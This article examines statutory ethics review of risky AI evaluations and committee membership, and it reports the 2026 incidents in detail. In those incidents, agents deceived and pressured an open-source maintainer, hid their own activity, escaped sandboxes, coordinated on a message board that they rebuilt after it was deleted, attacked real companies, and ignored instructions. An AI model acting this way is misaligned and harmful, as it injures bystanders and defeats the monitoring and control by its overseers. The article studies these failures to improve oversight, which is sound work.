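# Statutory ethics review of risky AI evaluations and the role of lay members

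## What a risky AI evaluation is, and what ethics review means

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The evaluator is whoever runs the test, such as an AI company, a government institute, a university or a specialist firm. Most evaluations endanger nobody; for example, a model might answer a few thousand exam questions, which a script then marks. A risky evaluation is one that could itself harm somebody, either while it runs or through what it produces. An evaluator might pay volunteers to plan a mock biological attack with a chatbot's help, or might give an AI agent (a model that can use tools and take many steps on its own) a hacking task and a live internet connection. In July 2026, agents in such a hacking test targeted real people and organisations.

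In an ethics review, a committee examines a planned study and asks whether its likely value justifies its risks, and who would bear them. Medical researchers have faced such reviews since the 1960s. Two newer questions are whether the law should require AI evaluators to undergo similar review, and who should sit on the committees, in particular whether they should include people from outside the AI profession.

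### How an evaluation runs

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. A "dangerous capability evaluation" tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as finding security flaws in software or helping to build a weapon. An "alignment evaluation" tests whether the model is inclined to use such abilities for harm. For example, a model that can write a working computer virus but refuses every request to do so has a dangerous capability but is not inclined to use it.

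The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, measures their hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* of 2026 describes the routine. An agent receives a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data on the network, and works on it unaided over many steps. The evaluators repeat the exercise because a model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. One comparison of two ranges in the summer of 2026 took 122 runs across seven models. The agent works inside a sandbox, a virtual machine that isolates it from the institute's other computers.

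In that comparison, AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. It did this because the evaluator wants to know the most the system can do. If a filter stops the model from answering, the evaluator learns something about the filter but almost nothing about the model. Filters also fail. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition that found more than 60,000 ways past the guardrails of 19 commercial AI systems. It also points out that the worst behaviour found in a test is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, so ordinary testing tends to underestimate the danger.

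*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends, for similar reasons, that outside evaluators get "helpful-only" models, versions that haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests. AISI's agents had internet access because a capable human attacker would have it and because they needed it to download tools. Internet access was then the default in AISI's cyber testing, but staff must now justify using it in a test.

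Other evaluations have people in them. An uplift study measures how much an AI system improves people's ability to do a harmful task. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want at least three arms in such an experiment: people working with ordinary tools such as a search engine, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. Their headline figure is a ratio:

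U = (performance of people with the AI) ÷ (performance of people without it)

A value of 1 means the AI added nothing, and a value of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If the unaided group scores zero, the ratio goes to infinity. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning sign, because the AI has enabled these people to do something they could not do at all without it. Published values vary considerably. In their survey of past studies, an OpenAI experiment with 100 participants on research tasks for creating biological threats had a value of 1.15, which is not statistically significant. A 2025 Anthropic trial, in which people drafted plans for acquiring bioweapons with the model Claude Opus 4, had a value of 2.5.

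It would be unethical to ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so Vaccaro and colleagues recommend proxy tasks, such as designing a protocol for a harmless protein that resembles a dangerous one. But skill at the proxy may not predict skill at the real task. The closer the proxy comes to the real task, the more the evaluator learns, and the more hazardous the study becomes. Sample size involves a similar tradeoff. Missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so they ask for studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. But a larger study also puts more people through the exercise, which increases the exposure to risk.

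### Who bears the harm

An evaluation can harm its participants, the people who agree to take part. A student paid to coax a chatbot into describing torture, for example, might sleep badly for a month afterwards. Shevlane and colleagues name distress among crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) as one of the more ordinary harms an evaluation can cause. Consent helps if the evaluator has told participants what to expect.

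The testers who run an evaluation can also be harmed. For example, a technician might follow a model's laboratory instructions to find out whether they work, and breathe in fumes that the instructions don't mention. Testers generally know more about the danger than participants do, but having a boss makes it harder for them to refuse.

Bystanders have not agreed to take part in an evaluation and may not know that one is under way. An agent told to break into a fictional dental practice might find a real practice with a similar name and talk a clerk there into resetting a password. That would be an out-of-scope action, meaning one that the agent's operators had not authorised. Evaluators may also involve bystanders deliberately. When the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4, it used the model to generate deceptive messages for a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where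 people hire help for odd jobs. Shevlane and colleagues cite this case as an example of how evaluations expose the outside world to a model. They warn that, at the extreme, a badly managed test of whether a model can copy itself to other computers could end with the model doing so.

An evaluation can also harm the wider public. If a team publishes the prompts that got a model to explain one step in making a nerve agent, a stranger could try them on a free model with weaker safeguards. Besides such elicitation techniques, Shevlane and colleagues list three other hazardous products: the results, since proof that an attack is possible may encourage people to attempt it; the test questions, on which someone else could train a model; and any model that researchers have deliberately made dangerous in order to study it. When making such a model takes original research, they compare it with gain-of-function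 work in virology, in which scientists give a virus new properties that may make it more dangerous. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator with access to a helpful-only model could use it to mount a cyberattack, though they think technical and legal safeguards can probably contain such risks. Researchers cannot ask the members of the public who might be harmed for consent, because nobody knows in advance who they will be.

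Testing too little can also harm the public. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed how sycophantic a version of GPT-4o had become. After its release, the model affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm, according to the Singapore International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. A committee that considered only the risks of running a test, and not the risks of leaving it undone, would misjudge the overall risk.

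### What an ethics committee does

The reviewing body is usually called a research ethics committee or, in the United States, an institutional review board (IRB). *Looking before we leap* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2022), a study of how these committees handle AI research, describes the typical procedure. Before the work begins, the researchers submit an application describing their method and the risks they foresee. Many committees sort applications with a checklist that flags features such as research on children or the deception of participants. One or two members may review a low-risk project, while the full committee reviews the rest. It can approve the project, ask for changes, or reject it unless the researchers redesign it. The committee usually does not review a project again after approving it.

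The principles behind these decisions come from medicine. The Belmont Report, which an American national commission published in 1979, followed revelations about a 40-year study in which the US Public Health Service deceived Black men with syphilis and withheld a cure. The report set out three principles. Researchers must respect people's autonomy, which in practice means getting their informed consent. The expected benefits must outweigh the risks. The burdens and benefits must also be shared fairly, so that one group does not bear the risks for another group's gain.

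Because of that heritage, a traditional committee concentrates on research subjects, and the Ada Lovelace Institute found that it does not consider other individuals or society at large. Of the four groups above, only participants clearly fall within its remit. A cyber-range test with no volunteers may have no research subject at all, and in the United States the legal definition of a human subject can determine whether an IRB reviews the plan. A committee for risky AI evaluations would therefore need a wider remit. The institute recommends that researchers state the broader effects of their work and that committees review high-risk AI projects at several stages. Review in stages suits agents particularly well, since much of what an agent will do becomes clear only once the test is running. The institute also concedes that wider harms are hard for any single committee to predict.

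### Security checks, audits and release decisions

People confuse ethics review with three similar procedures. A hypothetical uplift study shows the differences. A company recruits sixty biology students and tells them they are trying out a study aid. Half of them then use a helpful-only model to plan how to grow a dangerous pathogen. They work in a locked room, on computers that can connect only to the company's test server.

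The company's security engineers check whether the model or its output could get out of the test environment, who can log in, and whether someone could shut everything down quickly. The study passes their check. An ethics committee should still refuse it, because the students have not agreed to what they are actually doing, some of them will leave with dangerous knowledge, and a harmless organism might have worked as well. The committee should receive the engineers' findings, since it cannot judge the risk to bystanders without knowing how good the containment is, but those findings cannot replace its decision.

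Unlike ethics review, an outside audit examines the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as independent verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on secure access to confidential information. The company in the example might do well in such an audit even as a committee turned down its study, if its information security was good and the standards did not cover recruiting students. Auditors may also run evaluations of their own, and those can be risky too.

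Ethics review is also separate from the decision to release a model. Review takes place before the test, while the release decision comes afterwards and draws on the results. If the company had gone ahead and the students had gained nothing from the model, that result would have counted in favour of release, but the study would have been just as wrong. A committee can also approve a careful test, and the company can then decide, based on the results, not to release the model.

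### Statutory, binding and advisory review

A review is statutory if the law requires it, whether by an act of parliament, regulations, or a licence condition. A review is binding if the evaluator needs the committee's approval to proceed, and advisory if the evaluator must hear the committee's opinion but may proceed regardless.

Whether the law requires a review is separate from whether the review's outcome is binding. A law could oblige every evaluator to submit its uplift studies to a committee and wait thirty days for an opinion, but let the evaluator proceed as long as it publishes a reply to any objections. That review would be compulsory but only advisory. A company could also set up a binding review voluntarily, by writing into its own rules that a test server unlocks only when an ethics committee has signed off, though it could rewrite that rule once it became inconvenient.

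Pressure to undergo ethics review can also come from outside the law. The Ada Lovelace Institute observes that many academic journals and conferences refuse research that has failed an ethics review. This gives university scientists a strong reason to submit their work for review, but it matters much less to a company that has no plans to publish.

### Lay, unaffiliated and independent members

A lay member is someone who is not a professional in the field under review. An unaffiliated member has no ties to the organisation under review, such as a job, a contract or shares. A member is independent if the organisation cannot reward or punish them for how they vote. A candidate for a company's committee can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others.

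| Candidate | Lay? | Unaffiliated? | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired AI engineer who never worked for the company and owns no shares in it | Disputable | Yes | Probably |
| AI professor with a consulting contract from the company | No | No | No |
| The company's own receptionist | Yes | No | No |
| Local librarian whom the company selects, pays by the meeting and can drop at will | Yes | Yes, until the fees begin | Doubtful |

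Whether a retired AI engineer could serve as a lay member is a hard question because legal systems define "lay" differently. For British committees that review clinical research, the wording that the Ada Lovelace Institute quotes excludes registered healthcare professionals and anyone whose main professional interest is clinical research. Read literally, it would admit a doctor who had retired and left the register. The registration half of that test would not work for AI engineers, who have no comparable register. A rule-maker would have to decide whether "lay" excludes only people who work in the field now or also those who used to, and the answer depends on what the seat is for. If the member is there to speak for ordinary bystanders, someone who spent thirty years building the systems in question should probably not qualify.

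A rule based only on employment would count the professor as an outsider because the university pays the salary, even though the consulting fee gives the company influence over the professor. American IRBs must have at least one member from outside the institution, and that member can be an expert in the field. The receptionist is not an expert but depends on the company for a living. A committee could seat both people, describe itself as having both outside and lay members, and contain nobody who could comfortably vote against the company.

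Independence is the hardest of the three to write into a rule. The remedies that Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors would carry over to committee members fairly well: compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between the industry and the reviewing body, standard terms that stop a company from shopping around for a friendly reviewer, and ways of paying reviewers that make them less dependent on the company. The librarian needs that last remedy most. Affiliation does not always destroy independence. A tenured historian on her own university's committee, for example, is tied to the university but can vote down a colleague's project without fearing for her job.

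## The 2026 tests in which AI agents acted against outsiders

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had attacked or deceived outsiders during a test. Ciaran Martin, the first chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people were treating different failures as the same. OpenAI's agents found a way out of a closed environment. Anthropic and Meta had left their agents connected to the internet by accident, and AISI had connected its agents on purpose. This affects what an ethics committee could have done, because a committee works from the plan the evaluators submit. It would have known that AISI's agents had internet access, but it would have been told that Anthropic's did not.

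### AISI's cyber test of July 2026

AISI compared its two cyber ranges from 25 to 28 July, with internet access on and the developers' filters off. It found 19 out-of-scope actions across ten of the 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
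| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

About one in five Mythos 5 runs went out of scope. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The five models that stayed in scope averaged only about nine runs each, which is too few to show that any of them is safe.

In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in software that other people will install. Its target was an open-source project, whose code is public and to which anyone can propose changes. The agent researched the maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then invented several people and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. It also sent real people messages and files meant to get them, or their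 AI coding tools, to run malicious code. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, coincidental matches had led the agent to treat two developers unconnected to the test as legitimate targets.

Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. iTnews reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, in its one out-of-scope run, opened accounts with six outside internet services and used them in a failed attack on the test's own target.

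AISI noticed all this indirectly, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network on the morning of 28 July. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. Within an hour AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Later that day it cut off all access to the models and briefed the NCSC, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. But the out-of-scope behaviour dated back to 25 July, so agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days before AISI knew.

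AISI identified no resulting real-world harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who found it suspicious opened it only in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI concedes that some actions had a limited effect in the real world, and that in several cases only human vigilance kept the agent from succeeding. An ethics committee would probably also object that a government body's test subjected a maintainer to deception and pressure when he or she had never agreed to take part. A psychology study would need to justify doing that even if it left nobody worse off. AISI later worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left there and notify the users it had dealt with.

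### Why the agents went out of scope

AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to the agents' persistence at a hard task. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, but they tried deception among other approaches. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no solution within the rules. This mistake can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed and still went out of scope. AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It had not been clear to the institute that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. Nobody had built a real-time monitor for the runs.

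AISI's most important admission concerns the open internet connection. With earlier generations of models, the institute had accepted the risk because the connection made the test more realistic. It now says that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". In its public account, AISI does not say who made the judgement or when. A senior official may have approved it after a discussion, or a researcher may have picked a setting that everyone then copied.

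In either case, a decision about weaker models carried over to Mythos 5. An ordinary ethics committee could easily have made the same mistake, because it rarely revisits an approved project. If a committee had approved "cyber-range tests with internet access" in 2024, its approval might still have covered the runs of July 2026. To prevent that, the approval would have needed to lapse whenever AISI wanted to test a markedly more capable model.

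In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI tested whether a clear instruction would have stopped Mythos 5. They replayed the supply-chain attack in a simulation with no internet connection. During a long task, an agent periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly whether attacking would do harm.

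With about four pieces of added evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With 16 pieces, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They note that an evaluator would normally put such an instruction in the prompt, not in a summary, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how well an ordinary instruction would have worked. It probably would have helped a lot, but not enough to rely on without other safeguards.

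Mythos 5 was an extreme case but not the only one. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that real people would be harmed. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. A developer could have given a committee, as evidence, pages of sensible answers from Mythos 5 about the ethics of hacking strangers, but they would have been almost worthless for predicting what the model would do ten hours into a difficult task.

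### What AISI changed, and what it could have known

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that the institute could resume most of its evaluation work now that it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. By August, iTnews reports, AISI had also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations.

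None of the three changes is an ethics review. AISI says it also worked, with support from the NCSC, on how it makes decisions about risk during evaluations. That work may include some new internal sign-off. The closest thing to an approval step AISI has described is the rule that staff must justify giving a test internet access. When AISI announced the rule in August, it did not say who would hear the justification or whether that person could refuse access.

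In August, AISI said it intended to have METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and investigates incidents, examine the case independently. Järviniemi and colleagues later wrote that AISI was sharing the transcripts and relevant access with METR. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings. Its review would examine a test that has already happened, which differs from approving a test before it runs.

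If an ethics committee had met on 24 July, the day before the runs began, it would have learned from any honest application that the agents would have open internet access, that the developers' filters would be off, that nobody had told the agents to avoid outsiders, and that no monitor would watch them live. The committee could also have read in the news that on 21 July AISI had published a finding of cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and that on the same day OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken into another company during a cyber test. Together these facts gave good reason to ask whether the runs needed open internet access and who would be watching, even though cheating on a test is very different from deceiving a stranger.

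The danger was less obvious to people in the field than Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, made it sound when she told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." AISI says it did not anticipate behaviour of this extent and severity, and that others commonly configured their tests the same way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a firm that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. A committee made up only of such experts might well have approved the plan, perhaps with a condition about monitoring. Someone from outside the profession would have been less used to the field's defaults, and so perhaps more likely to ask why the agents needed to be able to reach strangers at all.

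No committee could have predicted that Mythos 5 would mistake two developers for targets, or that agents in separate runs would start sharing accounts. Only the transcripts revealed this, though a live monitor could have caught both while they were happening. The faulty prompts existed before the runs but would have looked fine to anyone who only read the plan. A trial run by someone who knew the intended solution might have exposed them.

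### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations on several of its models with reduced safeguards. The agents communicated through channels they had no permission to use, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, reached the internet, and got into other organisations' systems. An internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

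The agents seem to have been trying to cheat on the test. Hugging Face hosted the answers, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* says the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in software that fetches code packages. Hugging Face recovered records of roughly 17,600 agent actions, and the campaign involved four accounts at four outside services. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident to a new aircraft falling out of the sky on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

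At a security conference in August, OpenAI researchers described how the agents had cooperated. Scientific American reports that over several weeks the agents used an internal software tool as a message board to share attack methods, passwords and assignments. OpenAI rebuilt the system, revoked the passwords and deleted the board. The agents then re-created the board by another method and resumed their work.

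A committee would have found this test harder to review than AISI's, because OpenAI meant it to be sealed. The plan would have described an isolated environment, and no member could have known about a flaw that nobody had yet discovered. But the committee would have known that the agents were highly capable hackers working without their usual safeguards, and it could have asked what would happen if the isolation failed. It could also have asked which systems the test environment shared with the rest of the company, and what an agent would gain by getting out. If someone had mentioned that the answers were on another company's servers, Hugging Face would have been a fairly obvious possible bystander.

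Monitoring was the only way to discover the message board, and there were weeks in which to do it. Once the agents had rebuilt a board that OpenAI had deleted, the company had far better evidence of the danger than any application for approval could have contained. By then, an approval given at the outset would have been out of date, and the useful power would have been the power to stop the test.

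### Anthropic's four evaluation incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations in which it thought its model Claude might have reached the internet. In August it found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

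All four incidents happened in tests that the same outside partner had built. Each prompt gave Claude a fictional scenario, a target machine and a secret to retrieve from it. The prompts also stated that there was no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a configuration error.

- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in the public library from which most users of the Python programming language install their software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a real security company's database.
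- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It did so in four separate runs of the same test.
- An internal research model broke into accounts belonging to unrelated third parties, then stopped when it recognised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

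These incidents did more damage than AISI's, since the agents got into real systems and at least one company lost records. They also went unnoticed for longer. SC Media reports that two of the affected organisations Anthropic managed to reach had detected nothing until Anthropic told them.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had regularly referred to the internet as a simulation. By September it had decided that this was too generous, because the models had tended to read the evidence in whatever way let them continue and had been reckless about the consequences. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially of eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

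A committee reviewing the plans for these tests would have read that the agents had no internet access. Like everyone else, it would have wrongly believed this, and it might have approved these tests more readily than AISI's. To catch the error, it would have needed to ask for proof, such as a record of a failed attempt to reach the internet from inside the test environment. OpenAI had a similar accident in a test run with Irregular, a firm that builds such evaluations, where a fictional target's name matched a real web address. According to SC Media, Irregular later traced the incidents disclosed by its customers to one underlying issue in a single test scenario. Committees at different companies could each have accepted the same mistaken assurance from the same supplier.

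Anyone who read the four prompts beforehand could also have seen that none of them listed the systems in scope. Such a list would have mattered for Opus 4.7, which attacked significantly less often when Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An internet search might have shown that the fictional company had a real namesake. A member familiar with medical trials, where participants can always withdraw, might have asked how the agent could stop if something seemed wrong. The early version of Opus 4.6 apparently had no way to do so.

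Each of these runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to intervene. "You just don't test without monitoring," Martin told Scientific American. Anthropic tried several monitors on the old transcripts, and the results depended on the type. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and no real harm was possible. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in the AISI incident immediately. A careful committee would have wanted to know which systems Anthropic meant.

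### Incidents in ordinary internal use

AI companies also use unreleased models for their own work, and those models sometimes misbehave outside safety tests. The day before it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reported that it had withdrawn an unreleased model from internal use. Among other things, the model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private. According to Transformer, it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. OpenAI disclosed this at least ten weeks after it happened, by which time it had improved its safeguards and resumed using the model internally.

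An ethics committee for risky evaluations would have had nothing to review in that case, because the model was in daily use rather than part of a planned study, so nobody would have submitted an application. The company knew beforehand that the model was new and highly capable, but only monitoring could have shown that it was ignoring an instruction about where to put its results.

Anthropic disclosed on 9 October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was caught as spam, Fortune reported, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic described the overall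 impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Before a planned test, an ethics committee could learn that the model would have access to live public websites and ask the company to use copies instead. It could hardly guess that the model would submit a false tip through a police form. If the model did this during everyday work, the tip would look the same to the police, but no committee would have seen a plan beforehand. A company that found ethics review burdensome would therefore have some reason to describe its tests as internal use.

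## Review without a legal duty: METR, company boards, Stanford and Zurich

The AI evaluator METR, several technology companies and two universities have had committees review risky technical work although no law required it. These committees differ in who appoints them, what they see, whether they can stop a study, and what happens to people who ignore them. These differences matter more than whether a committee exists, because an organisation can easily set up a committee that never sees its most dangerous project.

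### METR's Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee

METR, which is investigating the 2026 incidents at Anthropic, began as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center. The centre ran the test in which GPT-4 deceived a TaskRabbit worker. ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave the centre, and it took the name METR that December.

ARC Evals mainly tested models for "autonomous replication," meaning whether a model could survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to run more copies of itself. Its old home page described how it kept these tests from hurting anyone. The model proposed one action at a time, such as running code or using a web browser. Researchers carried out safe, legal actions and showed the model the results. If an action could cause real harm, they simulated the result instead. When a model tried to email somebody,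 for example, a researcher received the email and answered it.

This procedure protects bystanders well, but it is too slow for the agents of 2026. At one minute per action, a person would have needed almost 300 hours to check the roughly 17,600 recorded actions in the Hugging Face attack. ARC Evals was also testing much weaker models, and even the most capable public ones seemed to fail at fairly basic steps towards replication.

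ARC Evals still considered its work risky enough to appoint a committee to oversee it. The announcement, ARC Evals' *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, gives two reasons. The experiments could cause harm without proper supervision, and publishing the methods in full could help others develop harmful capabilities. ARC Evals kept the main responsibility for preventing both. It also set itself the standard of imposing risks on society only if they were small compared with those that AI developers impose, and only if the benefits were commensurate.

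The part about benefits resembles the Belmont Report's requirement that benefits outweigh risks. The comparison with developers is more worrying, because it permits more risk as developers become more reckless. If a company is about to release a model that could help thousands of people hack, a test that endangers a handful of strangers will seem minor in comparison. The standard does at least cover society as a whole, not just research subjects.

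ARC Evals chose the first members itself. They were to advise it on the decisions with the highest potential for catastrophic damage, and they could criticise it publicly if they believed it had failed in its responsibility. They could not legally bind it, so they could not stop a test. ARC Evals did not list access to plans or transcripts among their powers.

The word "catastrophic" set a high threshold. A test that misled one TaskRabbit worker or pressured one software maintainer would probably not have met it, so ARC Evals could have run such a test without asking the committee. A university ethics committee would spend much of its time on harms of that size.

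Public criticism is a serious threat to a small non-profit that depends on its reputation, but the members would have found it awkward to criticise ARC Evals publicly. It was evaluating models for Anthropic and OpenAI, which would not have wanted anyone to discuss their unreleased products. ARC Evals also considered the details of its own methods hazardous. A member who objected to a test might have had to either keep the complaint vague or disclose dangerous information.

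It is unclear whether the committee still operates. In late November 2026, METR's website listed its staff, advisors and partners but did not mention an oversight committee. METR does not appear to have announced closing it. The members may still give advice privately, but outsiders have no sign that they do.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy is meant to keep its assessments of AI companies accurate and impartial. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though it accepts free use of the companies' models. These rules make METR's findings about a company more credible, but they would not help a stranger harmed by one of METR's own tests. METR names AISI among its funders and partners, and AISI has asked METR to examine its July incident. METR promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove when it assesses a company, and it should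 do the same when it reports on AISI.

### Ethics boards at Google, Axon and DeepMind

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as a collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. Two of the boards it discusses failed publicly.

In 2019 Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times a year and publish a summary of its discussions. Google employees petitioned for the removal of two members, and a third, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on Twitter in protest at how Google had set up the council. Google closed the council one week after announcing it, before it had reviewed anything.

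Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had a board that lasted three years. The board published two annual reports, and an outside group, the Policing Project, did research for it and helped run its meetings. In June 2022 Axon announced plans to develop Taser-armed drones for use in schools. It had not consulted the board, and nine of the 11 members resigned. Axon halted the project as they left. The resignations had some effect, but members can resign only once, and the board was effectively finished. Later that year Axon set up an Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which comments on a limited number of products.

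The Axon board's main weakness was that the company decided what to show it. The members were well placed to object to an armed drone in a school and did so as soon as they heard of it, but by then it was too late to give advice. An AI company could do the same to an ethics board by submitting its routine tests and leaving out the one that involves an internet connection.

DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, had an internal Institutional Review Committee that oversaw its human rights policy. According to Schuett and colleagues, the committee also played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group in April 2023. The merged company has since described an internal Responsibility and Safety Council, led by its own executives, that does similar work.

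### Five questions for designing a board

Schuett and colleagues set out five questions that a company must answer when it designs an ethics board:

1. What is the board responsible for?
2. What legal structure does it have?
3. Who sits on it?
4. How does it make decisions, and do they bind the company?
5. What money, information and outside expertise does it have?

The strongest board they describe is Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule Meta's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. It does not review AI tests, but comparing it with Axon's first board shows how much company boards can differ. The figures for Meta date from 2023 or earlier.

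| | Axon's first board | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 11 | 22 |
| Who chose the first members | Axon's board of directors | A special formation committee |
| Workload | Two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between | Part-time work |
| Pay | $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 per meeting and travel | Reportedly a six-figure salary |
| Source of money | Axon | A trust that Meta funds several years in advance |
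| Binding decisions? | No | Yes, about content |

Schuett and colleagues consider several possible responsibilities, from advising the company's directors to protecting whistleblowers. The one closest to reviewing risky tests is acting as an IRB that considers safety and ethics in general, not only the protection of research subjects. But they propose this for model releases and publications, which come after the tests. They mention evaluations only briefly, when they suggest further research on how a company should respond if an evaluation finds a dangerous capability. That was a sensible priority in 2023, when models were failing ARC Evals' basic tasks.

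They also warn that a board can make a company less careful, because other teams may rely on it and assess risks less thoroughly themselves. In a cyber test, the committee could easily assume that the engineers had confirmed that the test environment was sealed, while the engineers took the committee's approval to mean that somebody else had.

The main choice of legal structure is between a board of employees and a separate organisation under contract. Employees know whom to ask and can get information easily, but management can disband their board, and they may suffer for opposing a project their bosses want. An external board is more independent and can hold the company to a contract, though Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to make such a strong commitment. An external board could also serve several companies. In 2026, Irregular traced incidents at more than one customer to a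 single test scenario, and a shared board might have learned of the problem from one company in time to warn the others.

Schuett and colleagues stress a board's first appointments, because Google's choice of members helped bring down its council within days. They suggest that a formation committee with enough time and expertise should choose the first members, and that the board should choose later ones. The company, they say, should not be able to remove members because of their decisions. They expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise, but also want a diverse membership, partly because it makes a board more likely to notice unprecedented risks.

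Even a contract that makes an external board's decisions binding gives the board limited power. If the company defies the board, the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars might accept that to run a test on schedule. The contract could also let the company's directors override the board, for instance by a majority as large as the board's. Members of a board that is only advisory can still publish their objections or resign, as Axon's did, and employees may add to the pressure by threatening to leave.

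The rules for calling a meeting can matter as much as the voting rules. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board cannot respond properly to an emergency if only the company can convene it. AISI's test lasted four days, so a board with two fixed meetings a year would have been no use once the runs had begun.

Information is probably the hardest resource to get. A company might deliberately or accidentally withhold something important, exaggerate good news, or bury a problem in a long document. Schuett and colleagues suggest that boards also talk to trusted employees and check what they hear against other sources, such as internal auditors. For an AI test, the most useful employee to ask might be the engineer who set up the network.

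### Oversight by directors at OpenAI and Anthropic

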